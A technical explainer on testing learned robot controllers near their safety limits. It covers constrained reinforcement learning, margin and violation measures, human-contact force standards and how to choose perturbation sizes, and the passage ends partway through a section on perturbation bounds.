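# Near-boundary perturbation testing of learned robot controllers

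## Why trained controllers operate close to their safety limits

Near-boundary perturbation testing checks whether a robot controller trained in simulation still stays within its safety limits when conditions differ slightly from those in training. A tester brings the controller close to a limit, such as the maximum force it may apply or the minimum distance it must keep from an obstacle, changes one condition by a known amount, and records whether the limit holds. Ordinary tests mostly repeat the training conditions, and a controller can pass all of them while barely staying within its limits.

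Suppose a robot arm has to push a peg into a tight hole without ever using more than 9 newtons (N) of force, roughly the weight of a 900-gram object. The walls of the hole press on the peg with a constant 12 N in total, so friction resists the peg with 12 N times the friction coefficient, a measure of how strongly the two surfaces grip. At a coefficient of 0.70, the arm has to push with 8.4 N, and every test passes. At 0.78, the arm has to push with 9.36 N, and every insertion with the same controller breaks the limit.

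These figures are invented, but their scale is realistic. *Constraint-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Variable Impedance Control in Contact-Rich Robotic Insertion* (He and Deng, 2026) describes a simulated insertion controller that was trained under force limits of 6.5 to 9.0 N and had no access to the friction. *Manifold Generative Annealing for Contact Constraint-aware Impedance Control with Reinforcement Learning Prior* (2026) reports measured failures of this kind. Its insertion controller had to keep the sideways force under 20 N, among other limits, and completed 28 of 30 simulated trials safely. Both unsafe trials were in the setting that shifted the pose (position and orientation) out of its usual range, and their sideways forces peaked at 28.31 N and 22.81 N.

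A policy, or learned controller, is the trained function that turns a robot's observations into actions. A rollout is one run of a policy from start to end, in simulation or on a physical robot. A constraint is a requirement the robot must not break, such as the 9 N limit. A perturbation is a controlled change to a test's starting state, observations, actions, physics or scene. The nominal condition is the test without any perturbation, normally the same as the training condition.

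Peg insertion is also a contact-rich task. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) uses the term only for tasks that need dynamic and sustained contact with the environment, in which contact couples motion and force. This includes grinding and cutting but excludes simple pick-and-place, where the contact stays fixed once the gripper has closed, and throwing, where contact is momentary. A broader definition also includes tasks with repeated contact, such as legged walking. Contact makes safety harder in two ways that matter for testing. First, the equations of motion switch abruptly when the robot goes from free movement to impact, sticking or sliding, so a small change in conditions can change which equations apply. Second, commanding a position slightly inside a stiff surface produces a large force, so a position error too small to matter in free space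 can make the robot exceed a force limit.

### The constrained decision process

Many of these controllers are trained by reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error. After each time step the simulator returns a reward, a number that is high when the task is going well, and training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward. In safe reinforcement learning the simulator also returns a second number, the cost, for breaking a constraint. The cost is often either 1 or 0. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents a benchmark that includes a robot-hand task in which the cost is 1 at every step when a particular finger joint is outside the range from −10° to 10°.

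The standard formulation is the constrained Markov decision process. It consists of the possible states and actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, a distribution of starting states, the reward $r$, the cost $c$, and a cost limit $\kappa$. For a policy $\pi$, define the expected total reward and the expected total cost as

$$J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big], \qquad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big],$$

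where $\gamma$, a number slightly below 1, makes later steps count a little less. Training then looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le \kappa.$$

Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed this as the common formalism for the field. The obvious alternative is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward whenever the robot does something unsafe. Their objection was that nobody can tell before training which size of penalty yields which level of safety. If it is too small the policy learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too severe the policy may learn nothing. (The insertion policy of He and Deng learned its force limit through penalties of this sort, without any guarantee, and 85.8% of its insertions were compliant successes, meaning that they finished without breaking the limit.)

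A person chooses the cost limit $\kappa$, and any value above zero lets the policy break the constraint some of the time. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) sets the limit at 5 in all six of its tasks. Three of these tasks reward a simulated robot for moving around a circle and constrain it to a safe region narrower than the circle. A rollout lasts 300 steps and each step outside the region adds a cost of 1, so a policy that averages five steps outside the region per rollout counts as satisfying the constraint.

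Ray and colleagues list three other formulations that limit bad outcomes more strictly: a cap on the probability that the total cost exceeds a given amount, a cap on the average cost of the worst few per cent of rollouts, and a separate cap for each state. The argument below about optimal policies concerns the expected-cost version.

### Three different boundaries

Writers on safe control use "the boundary" to mean at least three things. The first is a boundary in states, the set of physical situations in which the robot has just reached its limit, such as the peg pressing with exactly 9 N. The second is a boundary among policies, the set of policies whose expected cost equals the allowance, $J_c(\pi) = \kappa$. The third is a boundary in test conditions, beyond which violations become common. In the peg example, it lies at a friction coefficient of 0.75, where the required push reaches 9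 N. For a system without such a clear threshold, the tester has to define "common", for instance as violations in more than 5% of rollouts.

A policy can be near the boundary in states while its expected cost is far below $\kappa$, or the reverse. With a force limit of 9 N, an arm that pushes with 8.9 N in every insertion comes within 0.1 N of the limit in every rollout, yet its expected cost is zero. A second arm might push gently in 99 rollouts out of 100 and jam badly in the other one. Its expected cost can be exactly $\kappa$ even though almost none of its rollouts come near the force limit. A cost of 1 or 0 doesn't distinguish 8.9 N from 5 N, since both are below the limit, or a step at 9.1 N from a step at 30 N, since both are above it.

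Perturbation tests measure the boundary in test conditions. The other two help to predict where it will lie, and only roughly.

### Why the best policy uses up its cost allowance

Liu and colleagues gave a theoretical reason to expect unsafe behaviour. They call a policy *tempting* if it earns more reward than $\pi^*$, the best policy that respects the cost limit. Every tempting policy must break the limit, since otherwise $\pi^*$ would not be the best permitted policy. If no tempting policy exists, ordinary reward maximisation already yields a permitted policy and the constraint makes no difference. The interesting problems are therefore those in which some unsafe policy earns more reward than any safe one.

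In such problems, they proved, the best permitted policy uses its allowance exactly: $J_c(\pi^*) = \kappa$. The proof supposes the opposite, that $\pi^*$ leaves some of the allowance unused, and builds something better. Let $\pi'$ be a tempting policy. Before each rollout, toss a biased coin and run $\pi'$ with probability

$$\alpha = \frac{\kappa - J_c(\pi^*)}{J_c(\pi') - J_c(\pi^*)},$$

and $\pi^*$ otherwise. Since $J_c(\pi^*) < \kappa < J_c(\pi')$, this $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. The expected cost of the mixture is $\alpha J_c(\pi') + (1-\alpha) J_c(\pi^*)$, which works out at exactly $\kappa$, so the mixture is permitted. Its expected reward is $\alpha J_r(\pi') + (1-\alpha) J_r(\pi^*)$, which is more than $J_r(\pi^*)$ because $\pi'$ earns more. So $\pi^*$ was not the best permitted policy after all.

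Suppose a slow way of inserting the peg earns a reward of 100 at an expected cost of 2, a fast way earns 160 at an expected cost of 12, and the cost limit is 5. The fast policy alone exceeds the limit, but a controller can use it in a fraction $\alpha = (5-2)/(12-2) = 0.3$ of rollouts and use the slow policy in the rest. Its expected cost is then $0.3 \times 12 + 0.7 \times 2 = 5$, exactly at the limit, and its expected reward is $0.3 \times 160 + 0.7 \times 100 = 118$, compared with 100 for the slow policy alone.

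If friction rises just enough to add 1 to the expected cost of each way of inserting, the slow policy's expected cost goes from 2 to 3 and stays within the limit, but the mixture's goes from 5 to 6 and exceeds it. When a policy's expected cost is already at the limit, any perturbation that raises it pushes it over.

Liu and colleagues derived an upper bound on a permitted policy's expected cost when every observation may be off by a distance of up to $\epsilon$. The bound equals the cost limit $\kappa$ when $\epsilon$ is zero and grows with $\epsilon$ and with $L$, a measure of how sharply the policy's actions change when its observations do. The bound is too loose to replace testing. Their experiments used a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.995$ and $\epsilon = 0.025$. With those values, a cost of at most 1 per step, and an illustrative $L = 1$, the bound is more than 41,000, although the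 discounted cost of a rollout cannot exceed 200.

### What the argument leaves open

The result holds in expectation, so the cost of a single rollout may be far above or below $\kappa$. In the numerical example, the slow rollouts have an average cost of 2 and the fast ones 12, and perhaps no rollout has a cost of 5. Costs also vary widely among rollouts of trained policies. On the task of flying a drone in a circle, the basic policies of Liu and colleagues had a mean cost of 4.55 without any perturbation, just inside the limit of 5, with a standard deviation of 6.58. Because cost cannot be negative, some rollouts must have had costs above 11 to produce that standard deviation.

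The proof also needs a larger class of policies. The controller must toss a coin at the start and store the result throughout the rollout, which an ordinary policy cannot do because it depends only on the current state. Liu and colleagues say the larger class is often unnecessary, because in most environments the attainable pairs of reward and cost form a connected set and some ordinary policy will have a cost of exactly $\kappa$. However, this only shows that such a policy exists, and it may still earn less reward than a policy with cost 3.

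A newer proof in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) closes this gap for processes with finitely many states and actions, when every policy that depends only on the current state is allowed. The proof represents each policy by its occupancy measure, the discounted share of time it spends on each combination of state and action. Expected reward and expected cost are both weighted sums of these shares, and any blend of two policies' shares is also the set of shares of some such policy. A single policy can therefore achieve the blend state by state within each rollout, without the coin toss between rollouts. If every policy that maximises reward alone breaks the limit, then every best permitted policy has an expected cost of exactly $\kappa$. This conclusion applies to a neural network only if the network can represent a policy as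 good as the best permitted one.

The third restriction matters most in practice. Both proofs concern optimal policies, and training does not reliably find them.

### Where training leaves a policy

Fan and colleagues write that standard gradient-based methods "often settle in the feasible interior", leaving part of the cost allowance unused. Older results from Liu and colleagues support this. They averaged the unperturbed cost of each of their six basic policies over 50 rollouts and five training seeds (the random starting points of separate training runs). Only two policies came near the limit of 5, with costs of 4.47 and 4.55, while the other four had costs of 0.00, 0.16, 1.30 and 1.32.

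The benchmark of Ji and colleagues covers more tasks, and its results vary more. PPO-Lagrangian, a widely used method that adjusts the weight on cost during training according to the violations it observes, produced policies for 26 single-robot tasks. The cost was less than half the limit on 11 tasks, above the limit on seven, and within 10% of the limit on only two. The same learning algorithm without a constraint exceeded the limit on all 26 tasks, by factors of 1.3 to 38, which suggests that unsafe behaviour increased reward. The theorem's premise therefore roughly held, but the trained policies still missed the point where the optimum should lie, some above it and some below.

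Fan and colleagues treat the unused allowance as waste and designed a training method to remove it. Let $g_r$ and $g_c$ be the directions in which a small change to the policy's parameters raises reward and cost fastest. Each step of their method combines two movements:

$$g_{\text{up}} = \Big(g_r - \frac{\langle g_r, g_c\rangle}{\|g_c\|^2}\, g_c\Big) \;-\; \eta\,\hat\delta\,\frac{g_c}{\|g_c\| + \varepsilon}.$$

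The bracketed term is the reward direction with its cost-changing part removed, so to a first approximation it improves reward and leaves cost unchanged. In the second term, $\hat\delta$ estimates $J_c(\pi) - \kappa$, the signed distance from the cost limit, $\eta$ sets the strength of the correction, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. This term lowers the cost when the policy is over the limit and, by design, raises it to the limit when the policy is under.

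With exact gradients and some regularity conditions, the new method's cost provably converges to the limit from either side. The proof does not cover the practical version, which works from sampled estimates. In a test of that version on one navigation task, two existing methods, CRPO and ESPO, stayed well inside the limit, while the new method kept its cost close to it and earned the highest reward. One task is weak evidence of how the method would rank elsewhere. It still helps a tester to know how a policy was trained, because one trained with this method should, by design, have almost no slack in expected cost.

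An expected cost well below the limit does not offer much protection either. In the perturbation experiments of Liu and colleagues, even policies with nominal costs near zero went far over the limit. The reward design may explain this. Three of the tasks reward the robot for covering ground quickly and impose a cost when it exceeds a speed threshold or crosses either of the two lines that bound its track. The best way to earn reward at no cost is to stay between the lines and run just under the speed threshold, so a policy can incur no cost and still spend most of each rollout in states close to the boundary. A slight error in its reading of its own speed is then enough to take it over the threshold. The reward pushes policies towards the limit whether or not training reaches the optimum that the theorem describes.

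### Policies trained by imitation

None of this applies directly to imitation learning, in which a person or a planning program demonstrates the task and training adjusts the policy to make the demonstrated actions as likely as possible. Training this way involves no reward that pulls the robot towards a limit and no cost allowance to use up. *To Do or Not to Do* (2026) notes that researchers in the area have mostly counted completed tasks, regardless of how well the robot performed them, and that safety constraints are often context-dependent and hard to extract from demonstrations. Spilling a jar of liquid, for example, is a serious hazard in an older person's home but may matter less in a factory.

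Learned policies need testing because they encounter situations that their demonstrations did not cover. Aboudonia and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning*, distinguish two causes. The policy's own small errors can carry the robot into such situations, and so can uncertainty in the robot or its surroundings, even if the policy copies the demonstrations well.

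In *ManiGuard*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much safety controllers learn from safe examples. They wrote safety rules for 200 simulated household tasks. The rules included not toppling or dropping anything, and closing a jar before lifting it. A program checked them at every simulation step. The team generated demonstrations and kept only those that completed the task without breaking a rule, 40 per task and 8,000 in total. They used these to fine-tune four vision-language-action models, which are large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements.

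Fine-tuning made the models safer when handling objects. Among rollouts in which the robot touched a relevant object, the share with a violation fell from 54% to 21% for the best model. But across the four fine-tuned models, that share was still 21 to 42%, even in scenes that matched the training conditions. Among rollouts that completed the task, 6 to 21% broke a rule. More demonstrations of the same kind did not eliminate the violations.

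One likely contributor is that demonstrations are checked only for whether the robot stayed within a limit, not for how close it came. A demonstration that clears a neighbouring glass by 2 mm passes just as one that clears it by 10 cm does, and the policy learns to reproduce either. A tester of such a policy has no cost limit or training cost to start from, so they have to state the constraint separately, in quantities the simulator can measure.

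## Turning a safety requirement into a measurable margin

A margin is the signed distance between a measured quantity and its limit. For a force limit $F_{\max}$ and a force $F(t)$ at time $t$, the margin is

$$m(t) = F_{\max} - F(t),$$

which is positive while the constraint holds and negative once the force exceeds the limit. For a minimum clearance the subtraction runs the other way, actual clearance minus required clearance, so a positive number still means that the constraint holds. The margin of a whole rollout is the lowest value it reaches:

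$$m_{\text{rollout}} = \min_t\, m(t).$$

If the limit for a peg insertion is 7.5 N and the force peaks at 7.2 N, the rollout has a margin of 0.3 N. The average force might be only 3 N, which would not show how close the arm came to the limit.

### Reading the force often enough

Simulators usually update the physics much more often than the policy acts. Suppose the physics runs at 1,000 steps per second and the policy at 20 actions per second, which gives 50 physics steps per action. The force limit is 7.5 N, and the force stays at 7.2 N except for one physics step at 8.1 N. A test script that reads the force only when the policy acts has a one in 50 chance of catching the spike, if the spike is equally likely to fall on any step in the cycle. If the script misses the spike, it records a lowest margin of +0.3 N instead of −0.6 N. More rollouts won't help if the spike always comes just after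 a new command and the script always reads the force just before one. Tracking the highest force inside the physics loop and passing that value to the script at each action solves the problem.

Reading the force at every physics step can capture a peak that lasts only one millisecond, which may not matter. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), guidance from the German Social Accident Insurance on robots that work beside people, recommends at least 1,000 readings per second, followed by a fourth-order Butterworth filter that suppresses frequencies above 100 hertz. In the example, that filter lowers the peak from 8.1 N to about 7.4 N, for a margin of about +0.1 N. The same rollout therefore has a margin of +0.3, −0.6 or +0.1 N, depending on how the tester reads the force. The filter is meant for contact with the human body, and a brittle part may need a different one. A margin is hard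 to interpret unless the tester also reports the sampling rate and the filter.

Violations can also occur between the points of a planned motion. Foland, Cohn and colleagues (2025) studied diffusion policies, which produce a short sequence of future actions by gradually removing noise from a random one, in *How Well do Diffusion Policies Learn Kinematic Constraint Manifolds?* Two simulated arms had to lift a box onto a shelf while keeping their grippers in a constant position and orientation relative to each other. The policy predicted 16 commands at a time, and the robot carried out the first eight. The control system moved the joint angles in straight lines from one command to the next.

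The team measured the constraint only at the predicted commands, because the motion between commands might break it even when the commands themselves did not. The joint angles that keep the grippers aligned form a curved set, so a straight line between two points in the set leaves it. On a circle with a radius of 50 cm, for example, the straight line between two points 10 degrees apart runs up to 1.9 mm inside the circle. Measuring only the commands let the team study what the policy itself had learned, apart from the rest of the control system. A safety test, however, has to compute the margin along the motion that the robot actually carries out.

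A requirement to keep something constant also needs a tolerance, since no real motion meets it exactly. The margin is the tolerance minus the error. Task success is a poor guide to choosing the tolerance. Foland and colleagues added disturbances to their demonstrations until the grippers' relative position was off by 2 cm on average, and the demonstrations could still complete the task. Flexible grippers can absorb an error of that size while pressing on the box hard enough to damage it.

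### One severe violation or many mild ones

Testers can measure the severity of a constraint violation in several ways, which can rank the same rollouts differently. For example, in one invented rollout, A, the force exceeds the 7.5 N limit in two separate steps, once at 12 N and once at 8 N. In another, B, it stays at 8 N for six consecutive steps.

| Measure | Rollout A | Rollout B | Worse rollout |
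|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no verdict | violation | violation | tie |
| Total cost, 1 per step over the limit | 2 | 6 | B |
| Total cost, newtons over the limit | 5.0 | 3.0 | A |
| Longest run of consecutive violations | 1 step | 6 steps | B |
| Lowest margin (peak force) | −4.5 N | −0.5 N | A |

Even the two versions of total cost rank A and B differently, because B has more violating steps but A has the larger total excess. A published "total cost" is therefore hard to interpret without its definition.

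Trajectories with similar total costs can also differ in their longest unbroken violation. In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) describe a task in which an agent has to get close to the centre of a circle without entering a forbidden zone, where each step costs 1. The longest unbroken stay in the zone is eight steps in one example trajectory and three in another with a similar total cost. They argue that a long violation does more harm than a few brief ones. Their measure divides the longest run by the length of the trajectory and takes the worst trajectory in each batch, because they designed it to monitor training. For a finished policy, the longest run is easier to compare in seconds, since six steps last 60 milliseconds at 100 steps per second and 300 milliseconds at 20.

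Peak cost is the right measure when a single large violation is enough to cause damage. In *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) define a strict constraint under which no state that the policy has any chance of reaching may have a cost above the limit. This is hard to evaluate, so they train with an expected peak cost instead, which is equivalent only when nothing in the rollout is random. Averaging peaks can hide a violation. If two rollouts peak at 5 N and 9 N, their average of 7 N is under a 7.5 N limit, even though the second rollout exceeded it. A tester should therefore compute the margin of each rollout before counting or averaging.

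The choice of measure depends on how the damage happens. A thin glass cracks at the peak force, but injury to a trapped hand also depends on how long the force lasts. Many policies were trained with a limit only on the expected total cost, so a tester who measures peaks or durations may be measuring something that training never controlled.

### Rules about timing and order

Some requirements concern when things happen. Suppose that whenever the force exceeds 6 N, the arm has to bring it below 4 N within 0.2 seconds. Signal temporal logic is a notation for requirements of this kind on measured signals. With $\Box$ for "at every moment" and $\Diamond_{[0,0.2]}$ for "at some moment in the next 0.2 seconds", the rule is

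$$\Box\,\big(F > 6 \;\Rightarrow\; \Diamond_{[0,0.2]}\, (F < 4)\big).$$

The logic also assigns each rollout a number, the robustness value, which is positive when the rule holds and negative when the rollout breaks it. Each comparison becomes a margin, so $F < 4$ becomes $4 - F$. "At every moment" takes the lowest value over time, and "at some moment" takes the highest value in its window. An if-then rule holds when the condition is false or the consequence is true, so it takes the larger of the two corresponding values. Together these give

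$$\rho = \min_t\, \max\Big(6 - F(t),\; \max_{t' \in [t,\,t+0.2]} \big(4 - F(t')\big)\Big).$$

Suppose the force is 7.2 N at some moment and falls to 3.5 N within the next 0.2 seconds. The value for that moment is the larger of 6 − 7.2 = −1.2 and 4 − 3.5 = 0.5, which is 0.5, so the arm recovered in time. If the force falls only to 4.3 N, the value is the larger of −1.2 and −0.3, which is −0.3, so the arm has broken the rule. The script repeats this for every moment and keeps the lowest result as the robustness value. If that value is −0.3, no change of less than 0.3 N in the force at each moment could have turned the violation into a pass. For the rule that the force must always stay below 7.5 N, the robustness value is the lowest margin. Because the robustness value changes gradually as a rollout nears a violation, it can also guide falsification, which uses optimisation to search for a run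 that breaks a requirement.

When requirements have different units, which one has the lowest margin can depend on the units chosen. A force margin of 0.3 N is numerically smaller than a clearance margin of 10 mm, but larger than the same clearance written as 0.01 m. Dividing each margin by its own limit removes this dependence. The force margin is then 4% of its 7.5 N limit and the clearance margin is 50% of the required 20 mm, so the force is closer to its limit.

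Rules about the order of actions often have no natural distance to measure. For example, one rule in Peng and colleagues' household benchmark forbids lifting a jar before closing it. They turn each such rule into an automaton, a small program that is always in one of a fixed number of states. The automaton for the jar rule has three states: waiting, satisfied and broken. It starts in the waiting state, and at every simulation step it reads from the simulator whether the jar is closed and whether the robot has lifted it. It moves to the satisfied state if the jar is closed, or to the broken state if the robot has lifted an open jar, and stays there for the rest of the rollout. Otherwise it remains in the waiting state.

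A robot that never touches the jar complies with this rule. A stricter version could also require the robot to close the jar eventually, but then an idle robot would count as unsafe, and no single step would be the violation. Peng and colleagues check completion separately. Their monitor never interrupts the rollout, so the robot can still finish the task after a violation, and the safety and completion results stay independent. The verdict is only yes or no, so a jar lifted one millisecond after closing passes just as one lifted five seconds after closing does. To get a margin, a tester can record the time between closing and lifting.

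Their scoring reasonably does not count a violation against the policy if it happens before the robot has touched a relevant object. However, the score depends only on the first violation, so if a glass topples by itself at the start, the rollout counts as safe whatever the robot does later. That never happened in their experiments, but changing the starting scene could easily cause it, so testers should discard or rerun such rollouts.

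### Which contacts count as harmful

A robot working among other objects will touch some of them, and most touches do no harm. Earlier benchmarks often recorded only whether a collision occurred or how many there were. Li, Eret and colleagues (2026) object in *RoboPRO* that these measures do not distinguish nudging a cup by 2 mm from knocking it off the table. Their benchmark of 80 simulated household tasks instead counts a rollout as having a harmful collision if any object that is not part of the task moves by more than 1 cm or turns by more than 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees), or if the robot presses on fixed furniture with a sustained force of more than 10 N.

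Movable objects and furniture need different measures. A 300-gram cup on a surface with a friction coefficient of 0.4 starts to slide at about 1.2 N, so a robot could push it off the table with far less than 10 N. A cabinet may not move at all, however hard the robot presses. Li and colleagues set the displacement thresholds empirically, and a tester should adapt them to the scene, because 1 cm is harmless for a stapler in the middle of a desk but perhaps not for a full glass. A tester who uses the furniture threshold also has to decide how many milliseconds count as "sustained".

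ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the international safety standard for industrial robot installations, also known as ISO 10218-2, includes limits for brief and sustained contact with people in an annex. The annex is informative, so the limits are guidance, not requirements. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026), the 2011 edition did not address collaborative robots. A separate technical specification supplied force, pressure and speed limits in 2016, and the 2025 edition incorporated much of it. The contact limits carried over unchanged, according to *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026).

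DGUV publishes the same values. For sustained contact such as clamping, the limit is 140 N for the hand, fingers and chest, 110 N for the abdomen and 65 N for the face. For brief impacts, which the specification defines as shorter than 0.5 seconds, most limits double. The exceptions are the skull, forehead and face, where designers should prevent contact. A force of 200 N on the hand therefore has a margin of +80 N if it lasts 0.3 seconds and −60 N if it lasts 0.7 seconds. Pressure has separate limits, about 190 to 300 N/cm² on the hand depending on the spot. Exceeding either limit is a failure, and a sharp tool can exceed the pressure limit at a modest force.

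Contact can hurt even when the margin is positive. The pressure limits come from a study of 100 people, and each is the third quartile of the pressures at which pain began, so about three-quarters of the participants felt pain at or below the limit. The force limits come from a review of 180 sources and concern very minor injuries. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* reports that newer impact measurements have gone to the standards committees for the next revision.

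The limits also apply to a particular way of measuring. *Conversion Table for Biomechanical Limit Values* (2022), a trial guide from DGUV's research institute, IFA, includes a worked example in which an impact may reach 250 N on the back of the hand, measured on a device with a stiffness of 75 N per millimetre, and 150 N on the arm, measured on a softer device of 25 N per millimetre. Readings from a simulated hand modelled as a rigid plate are not directly comparable with either limit.

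One way around this is to convert the force limit into a speed limit before contact. Zanella and colleagues set out the derivation behind the specification. It treats the collision as a robot of effective mass $m_R$ striking a body part of mass $m_H$ through a spring of stiffness $k$, which represents the tissue. At the moment of greatest compression the spring holds the energy $\tfrac{1}{2}\mu v^2$, where $v$ is the speed at impact and $\mu = m_R m_H/(m_R + m_H)$. A spring pressed with the maximum permitted force holds $F_{\max}^2/2k$. Setting the two equal gives

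$$v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{\mu k}}.$$

With an effective robot mass of 4.5 kg, a hand of 0.5 kg, a stiffness of 75 N per millimetre and the brief-contact limit of 280 N, the robot may strike at up to about 1.5 metres per second. If the hand rests against a table and cannot recoil, $\mu$ rises from 0.45 to 4.5 kg and the permitted speed drops to about 0.5 metres per second. The lower force limit for clamping would reduce it further. The same motion can therefore be safe near a free hand but exceed the limit near a hand on a table. The formula ignores energy lost in the collision and treats tissue as a perfect spring, but it uses the speed before contact, which a simulator can compute without relying on its contact model.

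Some tests use a stricter limit. In *ContactRL*, Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated arm to pick small objects out of a person's hand and counted any contact force above 50 N as a violation. The 2025 standards set the same maximum force for the weakest class of industrial robot. Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025) note in *New standards for industrial robots* that 50 N is below the onset of pain for every body area in the study behind the limits. In *ContactRL*, a policy rewarded only for reaching the hand exceeded 50 N in 52% of rollouts. Adding rewards for gentle contact, smooth motion and a slower approach lowered that to 0.2%. The first policy might have looked much safer at a limit of 140 or 280 N, so violation rates are comparable only between tests that use the same threshold.

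### Scoring safety together with task completion

As Zanella and colleagues point out, a robot can satisfy every safety limit by staying switched off. A weak policy can likewise avoid some violations because it does too little to cause them. Peng and colleagues tested three vision-language-action models as released, without training on the benchmark's tasks. Between 78% and 83% of the rollouts had no violations, but the models completed at most 1.8% of the tasks. In many rollouts, the arm never touched a relevant object.

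The team therefore counted a rollout as engaged once any part of the arm had touched an object that mattered for the task. Among engaged rollouts, the models broke the rules in 30 to 54%. The overall violation rate is the product of two factors:

$$P(\text{violation}) = P(\text{engaged}) \times P(\text{violation} \mid \text{engaged}).$$

Fine-tuning the best model, π0.5, on safe demonstrations cut the violation rate among engaged rollouts from 54% to 21% but raised engagement from 41% to 84%, so the overall violation rate fell only from 22% to about 18%. For a related model, π0, fine-tuning also cut the violation rate among engaged rollouts, but the model engaged so much more often that its overall rate rose from 17% to 24%. Judging π0 by the overall rate alone would miss that it became safer per attempt.

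Compliant success is the share of rollouts that complete the task without a violation, so an idle robot scores zero. It ranged from 7.5 to 29.8% across the four fine-tuned models. Li and colleagues call the same measure hard success. In their cluttered scenes, π0.5 completed 61% of the tasks but only 48% without a harmful collision, so roughly one in five completed tasks involved a harmful collision.

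However, compliant success does not distinguish harmless failures from dangerous ones. If two policies each achieve 30%, one might stop short in the remaining 70% of rollouts while the other might knock things over. The violation rate among engaged rollouts distinguishes the two, but it also makes a policy that engages only with easy scenes look safer than one that attempts them all. A tester therefore needs to report the engagement rate alongside both measures.

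Perturbations can also change how often a policy engages. Suppose a policy engages in 90% of nominal rollouts and breaks a rule in 20% of those, for an overall violation rate of 18%. Under a perturbation to the camera image, it engages in only 40% of rollouts but breaks a rule in 35% of those. Each attempt is now nearly twice as likely to end in a violation, but the overall rate falls to 14%, which makes the robot appear safer.

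## Choosing which perturbations to apply and how large

A perturbation suite is the fixed set of changes, with their sizes, that a tester applies when running a policy. A robot has more places to make a change than anyone can test, so it helps to start from what can physically go wrong and which limit the robot might then exceed.

| Where the change enters | Possible physical cause | Constraint most at risk |
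|---|---|---|
| Observations | Force sensor has drifted since its last zeroing | Maximum contact force |
| Actions | Worn gearbox moves a joint further than commanded | Joint range, clearance |
| Delay | Slow image processing or a busy network | Force on impact |
| Mass | Fuller bottle in the gripper | Motor torque, not dropping the load |
| Friction | Oil, dust or a new batch of material | Insertion force, slipping |
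| Contact stiffness | Metal fixture in place of a plastic one | Peak force |
| Object shape | Variation in moulding or machining | Jamming force, secure grip |
| Object pose | Part sits crooked in its fixture | Sideways force, clearance |
| External push | Snagged cable or a person's elbow | Balance, clearance |
| Camera | Knocked mount, different lighting | Collisions with nearby objects |
| Instruction | Different wording of the same request | Rules on which objects to touch |

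The damage from one perturbation often depends on another. An arm that approaches a surface at 50 mm per second and reacts 40 milliseconds late travels an extra 2 mm. This adds 10 N of contact force if the contact stiffness is 5 N per mm, and 20 N if the stiffness is doubled.

It also matters whether the policy can observe the change. In the insertion task of He and Deng, the policy sees a shifted fixture through the positions it receives, but it can only infer friction from the peg's motion and the resulting forces. If the socket moves by 2 mm and the sensors register it, the policy can follow, but if someone knocks the camera mount and the reported position is 2 mm off, the policy presses the peg against the rim.

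How often a perturbation changes during a rollout also matters. Li and colleagues set the lighting once per rollout but draw a new image shift for every frame. Shifts that change every frame partly cancel out, but a knocked camera is off in the same direction throughout the rollout, so passing a test with per-frame shifts is weak evidence that a controller can handle a knocked camera.

### When a change counts as small

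A perturbation to an observation is naturally compared with the sensor's own error. To estimate the noise, a tester can leave the robot still, record a few hundred readings and measure their spread. Comparing their average with a reading from a more accurate instrument gives the constant offset. The perturbation and the sensor error both have to be in physical units. Li and colleagues shift the image by at most 5 pixels, which would be about 16 mm on the table if a 256-pixel-wide image covered 80 cm, but only about 3 mm if the image were 1,280 pixels wide.

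The size of a perturbation to friction, mass or stiffness is compared with the uncertainty that remains after measuring that parameter. If repeated sliding tests give a friction coefficient of 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.03, a range of 0.24 to 0.36 covers two standard deviations on each side. But errors in two parameters may be linked. In the peg example at the start, the required push was the friction coefficient times the total force from the walls. A tester who has measured only the push, at 8.4 N give or take 3%, cannot tell a coefficient of 0.70 with 12 N from 0.60 with 14 N. Raising both 0.70 and 12 N by 10% gives a push of 10.2 N, which is outside the measured range.

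Tolerances on engineering drawings give the range for shape perturbations. If a peg may be 19.95 ± 0.02 mm wide and its socket 20.03 ± 0.02 mm, the gap is nominally 0.08 mm but can be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.12 mm. The tightest pair is rare, but both parts would pass inspection.

A perturbation's distance from the training range measures how unfamiliar it is to the policy, which is separate from its physical size. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (Goel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated plug insertion in which the socket's position varies by up to 10 cm in each horizontal direction, while the position reported to the policy is off by at most 1 mm. Moving the socket by 5 cm is therefore well within the training range, but misreporting its position by 2 mm is twice the largest error in that range. A tester should state both the physical size and the training range,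 because a violation inside the range points to a weakness that training failed to remove, while one outside it may only mean that training never covered the condition.

### Why one numerical bound is not one size

Researchers often limit a perturbation with a single number for a whole vector of quantities. Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2026), in *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, make a trained policy more cautious by having it plan against bad outcomes. At each planning step they add a disturbance $\delta$ to the predicted state and limit its overall length,

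$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\delta_1^2 + \delta_2^2 + \dots + \delta_n^2}.$$

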